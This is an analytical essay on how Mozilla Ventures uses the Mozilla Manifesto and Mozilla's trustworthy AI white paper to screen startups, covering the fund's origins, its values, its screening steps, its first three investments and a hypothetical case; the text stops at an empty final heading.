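# Mozilla Ventures' investment thesis: the Mozilla Manifesto and trustworthy AI

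## The fund and the Manifesto behind it

Mozilla Ventures is an impact venture fund, which means it buys stakes in young technology companies for a social result as well as a financial return. It belongs to Mozilla, the nonprofit group best known for the Firefox web browser. Mark Surman, then executive director of the Mozilla Foundation, gave the basic thesis in an essay that Mozilla Ventures (2022) published around the time the fund was announced: "find great startups that align with the Mozilla Manifesto". The Manifesto is Mozilla's statement of ten principles for the internet, and Mozilla later added four pledges. The meaning of the thesis therefore depends mostly on a text that Mitchell Baker, Mozilla's longtime leader, wrote in 2007 for contributors to a software project rather than for investors.

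### Where the fund came from

The Mozilla Foundation is a nonprofit that owns companies. *State of Mozilla 2025* lists several, including Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox; MZLA Technologies, which makes the email program Thunderbird; Mozilla.ai, which builds tools for AI developers; and Mozilla Ventures. The Foundation has no shareholders, and the companies' profits can go to its charitable work, but it still wants the fund to earn money. Axios' *Mozilla launches $35 million venture fund* described the launch as part of a search for revenue beyond Firefox.

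Mozilla first ran a pilot, Mozilla Builders, throughout 2020. This experimental incubator (a programme that gives very young companies money and guidance) backed more than 80 people, projects and technologies, by Mozilla's count. *Mozilla Summer Startup Studio and MVP Lab* (punsach, 2020), the call for applicants, offered investments of $75,000, mentors and workshops, along with an eight-week track for teams trying to ship a first usable product. Surman recalled that hundreds of founders turned up with ideas that were "very Mozilla", and concluded that the need was larger than a pilot could meet.

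Mozilla (2022) announced the fund in Lisbon on 2 November 2022, with an initial $35 million for companies between their seed and Series A rounds, which are among the first in which a startup raises outside money. The fund had already made three investments and planned a full start in early 2023. Its managing partner was Mohamed Nanabhay, and Mozilla's leadership page still lists him in that role in 2026. Nanabhay had been deputy chief executive of the Media Development Investment Fund, which invests in independent news media, and had earlier spent nearly a decade at the broadcaster Al Jazeera. He had also sat on the Mozilla Foundation's board.

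Surman expected the $35 million to grow through partnerships with other investors. In January 2026 the fund was still seeking more capital, according to Storyboard18's *Mozilla's Mark Surman seeks rebel alliance to counter Big AI dominance* (2026), while OpenAI alone had raised more than $60 billion. Mozilla's fund is too small to change the industry alone, and Surman never argued otherwise. He hoped that some of its companies would become the next Firefox and that other investors would notice.

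### What Mozilla thinks is wrong with venture capital

Surman gave the fullest account of the problem in an interview with TIME (2022). Surman said that founders who want to work on privacy, trustworthy AI or alternatives to Twitter already exist, but they "struggle to find capital that lines up with their values". Surman also criticised the effects of existing investment, blaming the pursuit of profit at all costs for the growth of the surveillance economy (businesses that make money from personal data), for the hoarding of data, and for today's monopolies.

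TIME illustrated the first point with an imaginary rival to Twitter that refuses targeted advertising and makes it harder for polarising posts to spread. Such a company would earn less, so investors who rank proposals by expected return would pass it over. Surman did not explain how venture money leads to monopoly, but one route is familiar. Venture funds expect many of their companies to fail and rely on a few very large successes, so they favour startups that might dominate a market. A startup with enough capital can then sell below cost until its rivals leave. Its early backers can profit even if the monopoly never pays off, as long as later buyers of their shares believe it will.

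If products that respect their users earn less, a fund that backs them, as Mozilla's does, must either accept lower returns or believe that other investors have misjudged the market. Surman's answer has some of both. He told TIME that the fund was not looking for "huge crypto multiples", only for good businesses and good returns, and in the essay he pointed to WordPress, Hugging Face, ProtonMail and Kickstarter as companies that put people before profits. These examples show that such companies can survive, but not how often similar companies fail, because the list includes only survivors.

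Surman based his diagnosis largely on what founders had told Mozilla, and people who apply to Mozilla for money are not a random sample of founders. Independent research partly supports him. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of AI startups, found that some entrepreneurs actively avoided venture capital, while others took it and gained more than money from the partnership. It also gives some support to Mozilla's remedy, since entrepreneurs may be able to preserve their ethical aims by choosing investors who share them. According to the study, however, Black, Latinx and female founders secure less financing than others and so have fewer investors to choose from. Selective matching could therefore widen the gap, which is a concern for a fund with inclusion among its headline values.

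Amnesty International and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre assessed the ten venture funds that had invested most in generative AI companies, and two startup accelerators. They concluded that leading firms were largely failing to check for human rights risks before investing or to address them in other ways. This fits Surman's complaint that mainstream investors neglect harm, but it does not test the larger claim that their search for profit produced surveillance and monopoly.

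Mozilla has since shifted its emphasis to concentration in AI. In the investment chapter of *State of Mozilla 2025*, it says that a handful of big companies dominate every layer of the technology, and that a growing movement of mission-driven companies and nonprofits could counter them. It still describes its investing as rooted in the Manifesto.

### The ten principles and four pledges

The principles, paraphrased from the current text of Mozilla (2007), are these:

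1. The internet is an integral part of modern life, from education to business to entertainment.
2. It is a global public resource and must remain open and accessible.
3. It must enrich the lives of individual people.
4. People's security and privacy online are fundamental and must not be optional.
5. People must be able to shape the internet and their own experience of it.
6. The internet's value as a public resource depends on interoperability (systems that work together through shared protocols and formats), on innovation, and on decentralised participation around the world.
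7. Free and open source software, whose code anyone may inspect, change and share, helps the internet develop as a public resource.
8. Transparent processes based in a community encourage participation, accountability and trust.
9. Commercial involvement brings many benefits, and a balance between profit and public benefit is critical.
10. Increasing the internet's public benefit is a goal that deserves time, attention and commitment.

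The four pledges commit Mozilla to an internet that includes everyone, whatever their demographic characteristics; promotes civil discourse, human dignity and individual expression; favours critical thinking, reasoned argument, shared knowledge and verifiable facts; and helps diverse communities work together for the common good. Mozilla writes that the principles and pledges guide what it builds and funds, so it makes sense for an investment thesis to draw on them, although none of the fourteen mentions AI.

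Only principles 2 to 5 contain a "must", which matters to anyone applying the Manifesto to a company. Principles 6, 7 and 8 are claims about cause and effect, which a company can hardly violate. For instance, a startup that keeps its code secret does not contradict the view that open source software is good for the internet.

Some of the Manifesto's firm wording came late. Baker (2007), in *Introducing the Mozilla Manifesto*, posted the first public draft to a newsgroup on 17 January 2007 and asked contributors for comments. One wanted the text to include open standards, and Baker replied that she had taken them to be part of interoperability in principle 6. In the version on Mozilla's site in April 2008, principle 4 also left privacy unstated and covered only security. Baker (2013) explained that "security" was meant to imply privacy but that readers did not take it that way, and proposed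 adding the word "privacy". MozillaWiki's *Manifesto/1.0 Changes* lists privacy as an "oft-commented-upon omission".

The revision also made other changes. According to MozillaWiki's *Manifesto1.0*, which gives a target date of 3 January 2014, it changed "should" to "must" in principle 3, expanded principle 5 from shaping one's own experience to shaping the internet as well, and replaced commercial "goals" with commercial "profit" in principle 9's contrast with public benefit. The revision was necessary because the Manifesto tends to use one broad word for several narrower ones, leaving readers to work out what it covers. An investor who uses the Manifesto as a test has to do the same.

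Mozilla added four pledges to its Manifesto in 2018. It announced them in a blog post for its 20th anniversary on 29 March 2018, and on the same day Steele (2018), in *Addendum to Mozilla Manifesto*, passed the news to a mailing list of the Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing. The Oxford Internet Institute's profile of Baker also dates the pledges to 2018, but Mozilla's Manifesto page gives 2017, when they were written. A copy of that page from 9 June 2017 still has the heading "Our 10 Principles", though work on the additions had begun by then or soon after. Gaudet, in *The Mozilla Manifesto Addendum*, remembered Baker telling an earlier staff meeting in Austin that she was working on an addendum, and Anarchaserver's *Mozilla worldview discussion*, a weaker source, dates the start of a public discussion of shared principles to April 2017.

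### From the headline values back to the text

The launch announcement gives privacy, inclusion, transparency and human dignity as examples of Manifesto values, and the note about the fund at the end adds accessibility. Baker, quoted in the same announcement, listed Mozilla's values as privacy, security and joy. No Manifesto principle is specifically about joy, though the third, on enriching people's lives, comes close. Mozilla Ventures' current website has no such list and refers simply to the values in the Manifesto.

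Privacy has the strongest basis in the Manifesto. A company that treats its users' privacy as optional clearly violates principle 4. But the principle doesn't define what privacy covers, limit how much data a company may collect, or specify whether a user's consent is enough to justify collecting it.

Inclusion rests on the first pledge. In *Mozilla's Worldview*, Baker told contributors that inclusion, multiculturalism and healthy global communities were key to how Mozilla saw the world, yet Mozilla had never officially set them out. The pledge that followed is more concrete than most of the Manifesto. Under it, a person's demographic characteristics should not determine their access, opportunities or quality of experience, so an investor can at least ask whether a product works as well for one group of users as for another.

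The term "human dignity" comes from the second pledge, which mentions it alongside individual expression but does not define it. The two can conflict. For example, a tool that lets people filter out abusive replies protects the dignity of those who receive them but reduces the audience of those who write them. The pledge does not rank one above the other, so reasonable investors could cite it both for and against the same product.

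Accessibility goes back to principle 2 of the Manifesto, which describes the internet as a whole as a resource that must stay open and accessible to the world, though in the software industry the word usually refers to design for people with disabilities. The first pledge does not mention disability, but may well cover it under demographic characteristics.

Of the five, transparency has the least basis in the Manifesto. Only the eighth principle supports it, and that principle concerns community processes. Baker's 2007 draft was narrower still: "Transparent community-based development processes". The setting was an open source project, where outsiders can follow how contributors argue and decide. For AI, transparency usually means something quite different, such as disclosing what data went into a model or explaining why it turned down a loan application. A company could do both without having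 a community process. Investors who want that kind of transparency need another text, most obviously Mozilla's 2020 white paper on trustworthy AI.

The short lists also leave out users' power to shape the internet (principle 5), interoperability and decentralisation (6), open source (7), the balance of profit and public benefit (9), and verifiable facts (the third pledge). Some of these ideas appear elsewhere in the announcement. Mozilla wrote that the first $35 million would go to companies that "protect privacy, decentralize digital power and build more trustworthy AI", and Nanabhay named misinformation among the problems he wanted founders to work on. Open source does not appear, which is odd for the maker of Firefox. Perhaps Mozilla did not want to put off founders who keep their code closed, but that is a guess.

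The absence of principle 9 is more awkward, because it bears directly on Mozilla's criticism of venture capital. Surman said at the launch that the fund was for companies that "put people before profits". The Manifesto sets a weaker standard. It credits commerce with many benefits and calls for a balance without specifying where that lies, so a founder could accept all of it while running a conventional, highly profitable business. Mozilla's more recent language is closer to the Manifesto than to the slogan. *State of Mozilla 2025* describes a "double bottom line", which judges an organisation by both its progress on the mission and its success in the market. Mozilla applies this test alongside the Manifesto when it invests in others.

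## What the 2020 white paper adds on AI

The fund's view of AI goes back to *Creating Trustworthy AI*, a white paper that Mozilla Foundation researcher Becca Ricks published with Mark Surman in December 2020, almost two years before Mozilla announced the fund. *Evolving Together*, an article in Mozilla's 2024 annual report, traces the decision to create a venture firm to what the Foundation had learned from its early work on AI. In *Backing bold ideas*, another article in that report, Nanabhay linked the fund's work to the problems of security, data privacy and ethical design that came with AI's rapid spread.

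Mozilla introduced the white paper as "more like an action plan" than traditional research, and as a blueprint for the Foundation's research, advocacy and grants. Like the Manifesto, it was not originally a guide for investors. To prepare it, Mozilla consulted scores of experts, reviewed the literature, ran campaigns about the AI behind Facebook and YouTube, and published a draft for comment in May 2020. Respondents included digital rights groups in Poland and civil rights activists in the United States, and the comments led Ricks and Surman to give racial justice more weight. The final paper broadly summarizes what people around Mozilla believed and sets out a plan that was still untested.

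### What counts as trustworthy

Mozilla Foundation defines trustworthy AI as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust", meaning technology that considers accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being. It took the term from the European Union's expert group on AI. "Demonstrably" implies that a company must provide evidence, but "considers" is a much weaker requirement, since a company can consider its users' well-being and then decide against it. The white paper defines AI very broadly, covering everything from simple algorithms and automation to complex machine learning, as well as the people who maintain the systems. By that definition almost every software startup is an AI startup, so the white paper applies to more of the fund's work than its title suggests.

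Two principles, agency and accountability, support the definition. Mozilla Foundation's *Introduction to the Theory of Change* explains agency as designing AI with people's control over their own lives in mind, with privacy, transparency and well-being as key considerations. Accountability means that companies answer for AI systems that discriminate, abuse data or make people unsafe. An investor can judge agency from the product, but accountability depends largely on courts, regulators and journalists, so an investor can do little more than ask whether a company has made itself easy to hold to account.

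The paper then lists what stands in the way. Mozilla Foundation's *Executive Summary* gives seven challenges:

- **Monopoly and centralisation:** only a handful of technology giants have the resources to build AI, which stifles competition.
- **Data privacy and governance:** developers often collect, store and share people's data invasively.
- **Bias and discrimination:** AI reproduces the bias in its data and models, and marginalised communities suffer most.
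- **Accountability and transparency:** many companies do not reveal how their systems work.
- **Industry norms:** companies release products quickly, without questioning the values and assumptions in them.
- **Exploitation of workers and the environment:** AI uses vast amounts of energy and human labour, much of it out of sight.
- **Safety and security:** bad actors may exploit AI systems to carry out more sophisticated attacks.

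Mozilla's launch post counted eight challenges, possibly because it treated climate as a separate one, as Mozilla Foundation's *Trustworthy AI White Paper* (2020) does in its online summary.

Several of these go well beyond the Manifesto, which does not cover labour or the environment. An investor guided only by the Manifesto would have no particular reason to ask who labelled a startup's training data or how much energy its models use.

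The white paper also fills the Manifesto's gap on transparency. Ricks and Surman draw on the scholar Jenna Burrell, who traced the opacity of AI to deliberate corporate secrecy, the public's lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of machine learning at scale. Each cause needs a different remedy. Research on explainable models may help with complexity but not with secrecy, for which the paper recommends outside audits and public archives. It cites the archives of political advertisements that Facebook, Twitter and Google opened under pressure, which show who paid for an advertisement, how they targeted it and how many people saw it. Researchers can search these archives for patterns of discrimination that no single user could notice.

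Ricks and Surman want the degree of transparency to depend on the setting. They accept that too much information can obscure as well as reveal, and that some systems may never be usefully transparent. In those cases, they write, we may need to reconsider using AI at all in high-stakes consumer settings such as health or credit. This is one of the few passages in the paper that could lead an investor to turn a company down, for example a startup that scores loan applicants with a model nobody can explain.

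### The theory of change and its debt to the Manifesto

A theory of change sets out the steps by which an organisation expects its actions to lead to a larger result. Mozilla's has a single final goal: "In a world of AI, consumer technology enriches the lives of human beings." Ricks and Surman note that this is close to the Manifesto's third principle, on enriching individual lives. They also cite the pledge on civil discourse, human dignity and individual expression as relevant to AI.

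The third principle is an odd one to lean on. "Enrich" is harder to check than "secure" or "private", and almost every founder believes that their product enriches somebody's life. Most of the practical content therefore has to come from the steps on the way to the goal. Mozilla wants four things to happen:

1. The people who build AI increasingly use trustworthy guidelines and technologies.
2. Early adopters increasingly embrace trustworthy products and services.
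3. Consumers choose trustworthy products where they exist and demand them where they don't.
4. Governments and regulators use new and existing laws to make AI more trustworthy.

Each of the four has four short-term outcomes under it. Ricks and Surman argue that progress is necessary on all four fronts. Their model is the browser market of the early 2000s, when regulators restrained Microsoft, open source developers built Firefox, web developers adopted common standards, and consumers switched. That history suggests that no single change would have been enough. The later outcome is less encouraging, because Google's Chrome eventually took most of the market and control of the web became concentrated again. If Mozilla is right, a venture fund cannot change the industry by backing good startups unless consumers and regulators also act.

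### What the paper asks of investors

Two of the sixteen outcomes are about investors. The full wording of Outcome 1.4, in Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla's Theory of Change*, calls for more "investment in and procurement of" trustworthy AI products, services and technologies. The plan lists this outcome under industry norms, which suggests that Mozilla saw money as a way to change how people build AI as well as to get particular products made. The shorter wording in the executive summary drops procurement, which is a real loss because a startup needs customers as well as capital, and a venture fund can supply only the capital.

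Outcome 2.3 calls for entrepreneurs to develop, and investors to support, alternative business models for consumer technology. Ricks and Surman explain in Mozilla Foundation's *Building New Tech and Products* that better products won't be enough if the companies behind them still depend on exploiting people's data. They quote the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who warned that a business built on vast surveillance and opaque targeting will inevitably be misused.

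The white paper considers two alternatives. One is to charge users. WhatsApp charged $1 a year before Facebook bought it and still grew enormously. But people may not want many subscriptions. In one survey the paper cites, 75% of consumers would spend no more than $30 on streaming services. AI has since made the problem worse, because it adds significant costs for each user, according to Mozilla's June 2025 strategy, while a service like WhatsApp can deliver another message for almost nothing. The other alternative is to keep making money from advertising or data analysis but use methods that protect privacy.

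Neither removes every incentive to collect data. Ricks and Surman point out that companies may still want people's data to train their models, and that the short cycles and constant testing of modern software development encourage them to watch users all the time. A subscription service can therefore be just as intrusive as a free one. This is useful for investors to know because founders can easily answer questions about privacy with "we don't sell ads."

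The paper's evidence that responsible business models are profitable is weak. It comes mainly from a Cisco survey in which 70% of organisations that had invested in privacy reported benefits in every area of their business. Those organisations were judging their own spending, and Cisco sells security products. Ricks and Surman conclude that companies which show they care about privacy increasingly have a market advantage, but if the advantage were large, ordinary investors would already be backing these companies and there would be little need for a special effort.

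Ricks and Surman suggest that foundations and other impact investors could set up special funds to encourage data privacy and new approaches to data governance. Impact funds had done much to draw other investors into green energy, they write, and the same could happen with trustworthy AI. Less than two years later, Mozilla announced such a fund, with a wider remit than the paper had proposed.

The comparison with green energy is incomplete. Governments supported wind and solar power with subsidies and guaranteed prices, and the cost of solar panels fell steeply. Investors could also measure what they were paying for, in units of electricity or emissions avoided. Trustworthy AI has no such unit, which makes it easier for a company to claim the label without earning it. In the paper's conclusion, the Mozilla Foundation warns against "trust washing". A fund that pays for trustworthiness without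 a good way to measure it could encourage trust washing.

Of the things investors might support, the paper is most specific about technical building blocks. In federated learning, which Google researchers created, a model trains on many people's devices and a central system combines the results, so the raw data can stay on those devices. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about an individual from the data behind a model. Startups can turn either technique into a product, and a venture fund can buy shares in those startups.

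The paper's ideas on data governance fit venture capital less well. A data trust holds people's data and negotiates with companies on their behalf, with an undivided duty of loyalty to its members. In a data cooperative, the members often own the organisation and share its profits. Neither structure suits an outside shareholder who expects a return. Mozilla planned to support this work through philanthropy, including a Data Futures Lab with partner foundations, which was probably the right choice. But it means the fund can do little to advance some of the white paper's most ambitious proposals.

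### Where the paper stops

The theory of change covers consumer technology, which Mozilla defines as general internet products and services for a wide audience. This includes social media, search engines, ride-sharing apps, smart home devices, online shops, lending algorithms and hiring platforms. It excludes government surveillance, police facial recognition and autonomous weapons, although Mozilla says it cares about these issues and supports groups that work on them. Mozilla reasons that new technologies often become normal in consumer products before governments adopt them, so pressure on consumer technology will also affect government use. That is sometimes true, but the internet and satellite navigation both spread from the military to consumers.

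Companies that sell to other businesses are the harder cases for the fund. A startup that sells tools to software developers, for example, has no consumers in the paper's sense. It can still qualify under outcome 2.1 as a maker of building blocks, but its effect on ordinary people then depends on what its customers build. The paper acknowledges that many of its examples come from the European Union and the United States.

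The paper's list of seven challenges also omits the loss of human control over advanced AI, where the danger comes from the system itself rather than an attacker. Its "safety and security" challenge is about attackers who exploit AI. An investor guided by these challenges would check whether outsiders could misuse a startup's model, but nothing on the list would lead them to ask whether the startup could keep a very capable model under control. In 2020, that may have seemed a remote concern for a consumer app.

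### Open source moves to the centre

Open source appeared in the white paper mostly in examples such as Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of voice recordings. Alotta, Byrd and colleagues (2023) gave it more emphasis in *Trustworthy AI Funding Principles*, advising charitable funders to make sure that the building blocks of AI are open source, if necessary by requiring it of projects they fund. They conceded that open source does not automatically make AI trustworthy. It allows the public to inspect, change and reuse the tools, which they saw as a first step towards accountability and agency.

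A grant-maker can impose that condition with little downside, but the advice is harder to apply to a venture fund, which has to consider how a company will earn money from code that competitors may copy.

*Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* (Surman, Bdeir and colleagues, 2024) updated the white paper and made "the centrality of open source" an explicit theme. Nanabhay was among the contributors. By then, ChatGPT and similar systems had reached the public, and Surman and colleagues thought the industry had taken a wrong turn. Leading companies had stopped publishing their research and begun to sell access to models that outsiders could not examine. Large technology firms had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to strengthen their own cloud businesses. Independent researchers therefore had less to study, and new companies found it harder to compete. Mozilla had come to see open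 source and broad access to markets as key to agency and accountability.

The update also changed the definition slightly. In 2020, trustworthy AI only had to consider accountability, agency and well-being. Now it had to "support" accountability and agency and "advance" well-being, which requires results. But the update also dropped the word "demonstrably", which had explicitly required proof.

Critics of open source AI argue that powerful models are dangerous in the wrong hands. Surman and colleagues reply that bad actors can abuse closed models too, and that openness helps safety because more people can look for faults. Their reply shows that secrecy doesn't guarantee safety, but not that open and closed models are equally safe. A company can cut off a customer who misuses a hosted model, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. This difference matters more for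 more dangerous models, and probably matters little for most of the small companies that a seed fund backs.

In the 2024 update, Surman and colleagues describe a debate between unbridled optimists and people who see AI as an existential threat. They place Mozilla in a third camp of "AI realists", who concentrate on present harms such as bias, discrimination and job loss. They expect openness to reduce catastrophic risks as well as everyday ones. Mozilla's position on catastrophic risk was therefore another argument for open source and did not add a separate concern to the thesis.

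### The five principles of 2025

In June 2025 Mozilla (2025) set out a 2026–2028 strategy for all its organisations. Mozilla Ventures' part is to invest in seed-stage companies and act as "radar". Mozilla identifies five Manifesto principles as particularly relevant: people's power to shape the internet and their own experience of it (principle 5), decentralisation (6), open source (7), the balance between commercial profit and public benefit (9), and the effort to increase that public benefit (10).

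This is nearly the reverse of the 2022 list, which had privacy, inclusion, transparency and human dignity. In 2025 transparency appears only as a quality of open source communities. Inclusion and human dignity drop out because none of the five is a pledge, although the white paper had cited the pledge on dignity as relevant to AI. Mozilla Ventures now describes itself as an investor in "open, trustworthy and secure technology".

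Privacy has changed the most. It appears under principle 5, where Mozilla wants technology to let people shape their own experience and "optimize for privacy (p4) where it matters to them most". The Manifesto says privacy must not be optional, but this wording treats it as something people may want more or less of. The strategy gives commercial reasons for the change. Mozilla believes that most users will accept the use of their data in return for valuable services, while a smaller group wants full control, and that AI has turned data from something to protect into something essential for good products.

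This can fairly be defended on the grounds that people who understand what they are sharing, and can stop, are exercising the agency that the white paper called for. The paper listed privacy as one consideration within agency, and Mozilla wrote in its December 2020 launch post that protecting users would have to include collecting and using some data. But the defence works only if the choice is real, and people online often press a consent button just to get rid of a notice.

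Mozilla also interprets principle 9 differently in the strategy. It now says that commercial players define the direction of AI and that the wider ecosystem needs strong public benefit players to balance them. The balance is therefore between different kinds of organisation, and no single company has to achieve it alone. This makes the principle harder to use against a startup that puts profit first, but it gives Mozilla a good reason to own a fund that looks for startups that don't.

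Mozilla has set a related target for all its products and programmes to document openly how they aim to advance the Manifesto. The baseline in June 2025 was 0%.

The shift could affect individual companies. A messaging app with strong encryption and closed code would have easily fit the 2022 values. Under the 2025 priorities, a startup whose open source tools let developers run AI on their own machines is a better fit than the app, even if the startup sells nothing to consumers. Mozilla says it still embraces the full Manifesto, so the messaging app would remain eligible.

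## How a startup is screened

Mozilla has described its screening process only in outline. Surman gave the clearest account in an October 2022 interview with TIME, saying that the fund first compares a company with the Manifesto and then considers whether it would be a good investment.

### The mission filter

Surman described the first step as a "mission filter" for checking whether something in the company's vision and product advances one of the Manifesto's 14 principles (his count includes the four pledges) and whether what the company is doing avoids harming any of the 14. He said Mozilla applies the same filter to itself.

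A company needs only one principle to pass the first question but must clear all fourteen to pass the second. Adding to the Manifesto, as Mozilla did with the pledges in 2018, therefore makes the first question easier to pass and the second harder.

Mozilla has written much less about the second question, which Surman raised in an interview that TIME condensed and edited. In the launch announcement, Mozilla asked only that products advance "one or more" of its values. In his essay for Mozilla Ventures, Surman asks for "alignment with Mozilla's values". The fund's current home page, *Investing in founders that push the internet*, describes its targets as mission-driven founders whose products advance the Manifesto. Alignment could well include doing no harm, but a founder who read only these pages would not learn that harming a principle might rule them out.

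### The ordinary review

Mozilla Ventures then asks the questions any venture investor would ask, which Surman listed as whether the founder and team are good, whether they understand the market, and whether the company is likely to have a niche and a business. He told TIME that the mission filter is "really the only thing that's different".

Mozilla Ventures also screens startups for financial potential. At the launch, Mozilla wanted companies with "big potential for commercial success". In its 2025 strategy, Mozilla expects the fund to replenish its reserves and ideally increase them, allowing 10 to 12 years for each fund. A company that served the Manifesto well but could not repay its investors should fail at this step.

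It is less clear whether a very strong business can make up for a weak mission. In the TIME interview, the filter sounds like a requirement that a company must meet before anything else counts. In the essay, Surman wrote that the fund would look at vision and values, then at team, product and business, and invest "where all these things add up". Read literally, that could allow a strength in one area to offset a weakness in another, although Surman may not have meant the phrase so exactly.

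The fund's limits on stage and theme, and its exceptions to them, suggest that it requires startups to fit the Mozilla Manifesto. Mozilla Ventures typically invests at the pre-seed and seed stages, slightly earlier than the range it announced in 2022. It considers companies anywhere in the world, whether they sell to consumers or to other businesses. In 2024 Nanabhay named the fund's three themes as trustworthy AI, healthy communities, and security and privacy. The fund will occasionally back a company at a later stage or outside these themes if its mission alignment is strong. Mozilla mentions no exception for a company with excellent prospects but a poor fit with the Manifesto.

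A startup's usefulness to Mozilla probably counts too. Under the 2025 strategy, the fund should find trends, talent and partners for the rest of the organisation. Mozilla should also look for startups that use computing power more efficiently, because AI's heavy demand for computing favours the largest companies. If two startups fit the Manifesto equally well, the fund would presumably favour the one that could help Mozilla's own developers.

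### Side letters and the double bottom line

According to the strategy, the Manifesto was a formal part of the fund's decisions throughout the first fund. Mozilla doesn't explain what made it formal, so this could mean a written assessment of every company or just a regular agenda item at meetings. The fund also developed side letters, separate agreements that add terms to the main investment contract, as a "lightweight tool for aligning with founders".

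Mozilla does not appear to have published the terms of any side letter. In such a letter, Mozilla might, for example, ask a founder to report each year on how the product serves the Manifesto, or to tell Mozilla before changing how the company uses personal data.

Terms like these would deal with a weakness of the filter, which examines a company when it is very young. Startups often change their product, customers or whole business model later. Surman wrote that the first three companies had "opened up space" for Mozilla on their cap tables (the records of who owns a company's shares), which suggests that Mozilla joined as one investor among several. A small shareholder can rarely stop a change of direction by voting, so a written promise may be the best protection it can get. But a duty to report or consult would only warn Mozilla if a founder decided to start selling data, and would not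 prevent the sale.

The double bottom line is a broader test that Mozilla uses across its organisations. Mozilla's *Investing in a rebel alliance* (2025) sets it out in four parts:

| | In the world | At Mozilla |
|---|---|---|
| **Mission** | People have easy access to AI that is open and puts humanity first | All products offer a genuine choice of useful, trustworthy AI or no AI at all |
| **Money** | More and more responsible tech companies succeed in the market | Revenue comes from more diverse sources |

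Mozilla has not explained how it adapts this framework when it invests in other companies. The right-hand column concerns Mozilla's own products and income, so an outside startup can contribute only to the left-hand column.

The mission goal is much narrower than the Manifesto. It is entirely about AI, so a good password manager would do nothing to advance it. The financial goal is more useful for judging startups, because it gives commercial success a social purpose. If a responsible company does well, other investors have a reason to copy Mozilla. But an investor could then count revenue as progress on the mission, when revenue only supports Mozilla's argument if the company is still behaving responsibly.

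The 2025 strategy adds numerical targets to the framework for Mozilla's own organisations, but not for the startups in the fund. By 2028, Mozilla wants all of its operating organisations, up from 40%, to have at least one flagship AI product that actively advances the Manifesto. It also wants non-search revenue to grow by 20% a year, from about $90 million in 2025. The strategy doesn't specify how much financial return Mozilla would give up for a given gain on the mission.

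### Who decides

Much of this is open to interpretation, so it matters who decides. The Mozilla Ventures leadership page lists two partners, Nanabhay and Adam Mullinax, who has spent 14 years in private equity and venture capital. The board consists of Surman, Mozilla's chief operating officer Amy Keating, and Bob Lisbonne, a former venture capitalist who launched the original Mozilla project while at Netscape.

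Mozilla Ventures' *Our team* page also shows two seats on an investment committee, the body that normally approves a fund's deals. A startup directory names the members as Surman and Jane Silber, though it is weaker evidence than a list from Mozilla and may be out of date. If it is right, Surman, one of the white paper's two authors, also helps decide which companies live up to the paper. That should make the decisions more consistent with what Mozilla meant, but a committee with fewer ties to the text might be quicker to notice where it is unclear.

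Lucid Capitalism, an outside team of specialists in venture capital and in environmental, social and governance issues, played a key role in designing the fund. Surman also planned to keep talking to Responsible Innovation Labs and Startups and Society, and admitted that he and Nanabhay had "more questions than answers". Nanabhay has since joined an expert group on trustworthy AI investment at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, according to its profile page *Mohamed Nanabhay*. As far as its public accounts show, Mozilla has not adopted either organisation's guidance as a standard for its investments.

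### The first three companies

Surman told TIME why the fund made its first investments, and his reasons give some idea of how the steps work in practice. He spoke after the fund had decided, so his reasons show how Mozilla justified its choices and may leave out earlier doubts.

Secure AI Labs provides a platform for biomedical research on patient data. Surman called its approach "hyper privacy friendly", and such an approach would satisfy the first half of the filter under the Manifesto's principle 4, on privacy and security.

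The second half is harder because the company aims to give researchers faster access to medical records, which, as Surman acknowledged, are among the most sensitive information about a person. Even a very secure platform could therefore increase the total use of patient data. Surman answered that working with nonprofit patient advocacy groups aligns the company with patients' interests. These groups give patients some representation, but they can't consent on behalf of every patient whose records a researcher might analyse. An investor would also want to know what patients had agreed to and whether anyone could identify them from the results. Mozilla may have asked about this, but Surman did not discuss it.

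Secure AI Labs has an unusual advantage in the ordinary review. Surman saw a large opportunity in using AI for pharmaceutical research, with privacy as the main obstacle. If he was right, customers would pay for the privacy that the Manifesto values, and the company would have little reason to abandon it as it grew. This is probably the best situation a fund like Mozilla's can hope to find. Surman did not discuss the founders, the competition or the price of the shares.

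heylogin, a password manager for businesses, is a simpler case. It uses the encryption and the face or thumbprint recognition already built into smartphones, so that people can log in with a swipe. Better security again serves principle 4, and Surman pointed out that heylogin works across platforms, unlike Apple's or Google's password tools, which fits principle 6 on interoperability. The company charges for each user and so has no obvious need to sell data. Most of Surman's argument was simply that password managers are "a pain in the butt" and this one is easier. A conventional investor could have said the same.

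Block Party makes an app that lets people who face harassment on social media set their own limits on what they see. It fits principle 5, on shaping one's own experience, and the pledge on civil discourse and human dignity. Its founder, Tracy Chou, had faced online harassment and was well known for speaking about it, which helps with the question about founders. The most obvious weakness was commercial, because in 2022 the app worked only on Twitter, though the company was looking at other platforms. Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on the day of Surman's interview. The mission filter doesn't cover dependence on one much larger company, so investors have to catch it in the ordinary review.

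### A harder case

None of these companies presents an obvious conflict between principles, but a hypothetical one, Lark, does. Lark has built a speech recognition model for languages that large technology firms neglect, and lets anyone download, inspect and modify it. To train the model, Lark's engineers collected thousands of hours of voice messages from online groups without asking the speakers.

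Lark easily passes the first question because its model supports principle 7, on open source, and the pledge on including everyone. A strict reader would reject it at once on the second question, because privacy must not be optional under principle 4 and the speakers had no say.

Lark's founders could still argue that the groups were open to anybody, that the model does not reproduce anyone's voice, and that the speakers' own communities will benefit most. They might also promise to use only consenting volunteers from now on. To assess these arguments, an investor has to decide three questions that the Manifesto does not cover: whether a past wrong counts as something the company is "doing", whether a benefit to a community can offset a harm to its members, and whether a promise to change is enough.

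Lark's openness gets it past the first question, but it also makes any harm under the second much harder to undo, because the company cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

There is a fairly good argument for turning Lark down, or at least for insisting on a new model first. Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recordings, shows that getting consent is practical. More than 750,000 people have contributed over 33,000 hours of speech in 300 languages, according to Mozilla's *Driving towards a double bottom line, through participation and choice* (2025). But this argument relies on evidence about what Lark could have done instead. Another investor, also applying the filter in good faith, could cite the 2025 strategy's emphasis on open source, give more weight to the lack of any good alternative for the people who speak these languages, and reach the opposite decision.

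### Are the principles too vague to screen with?

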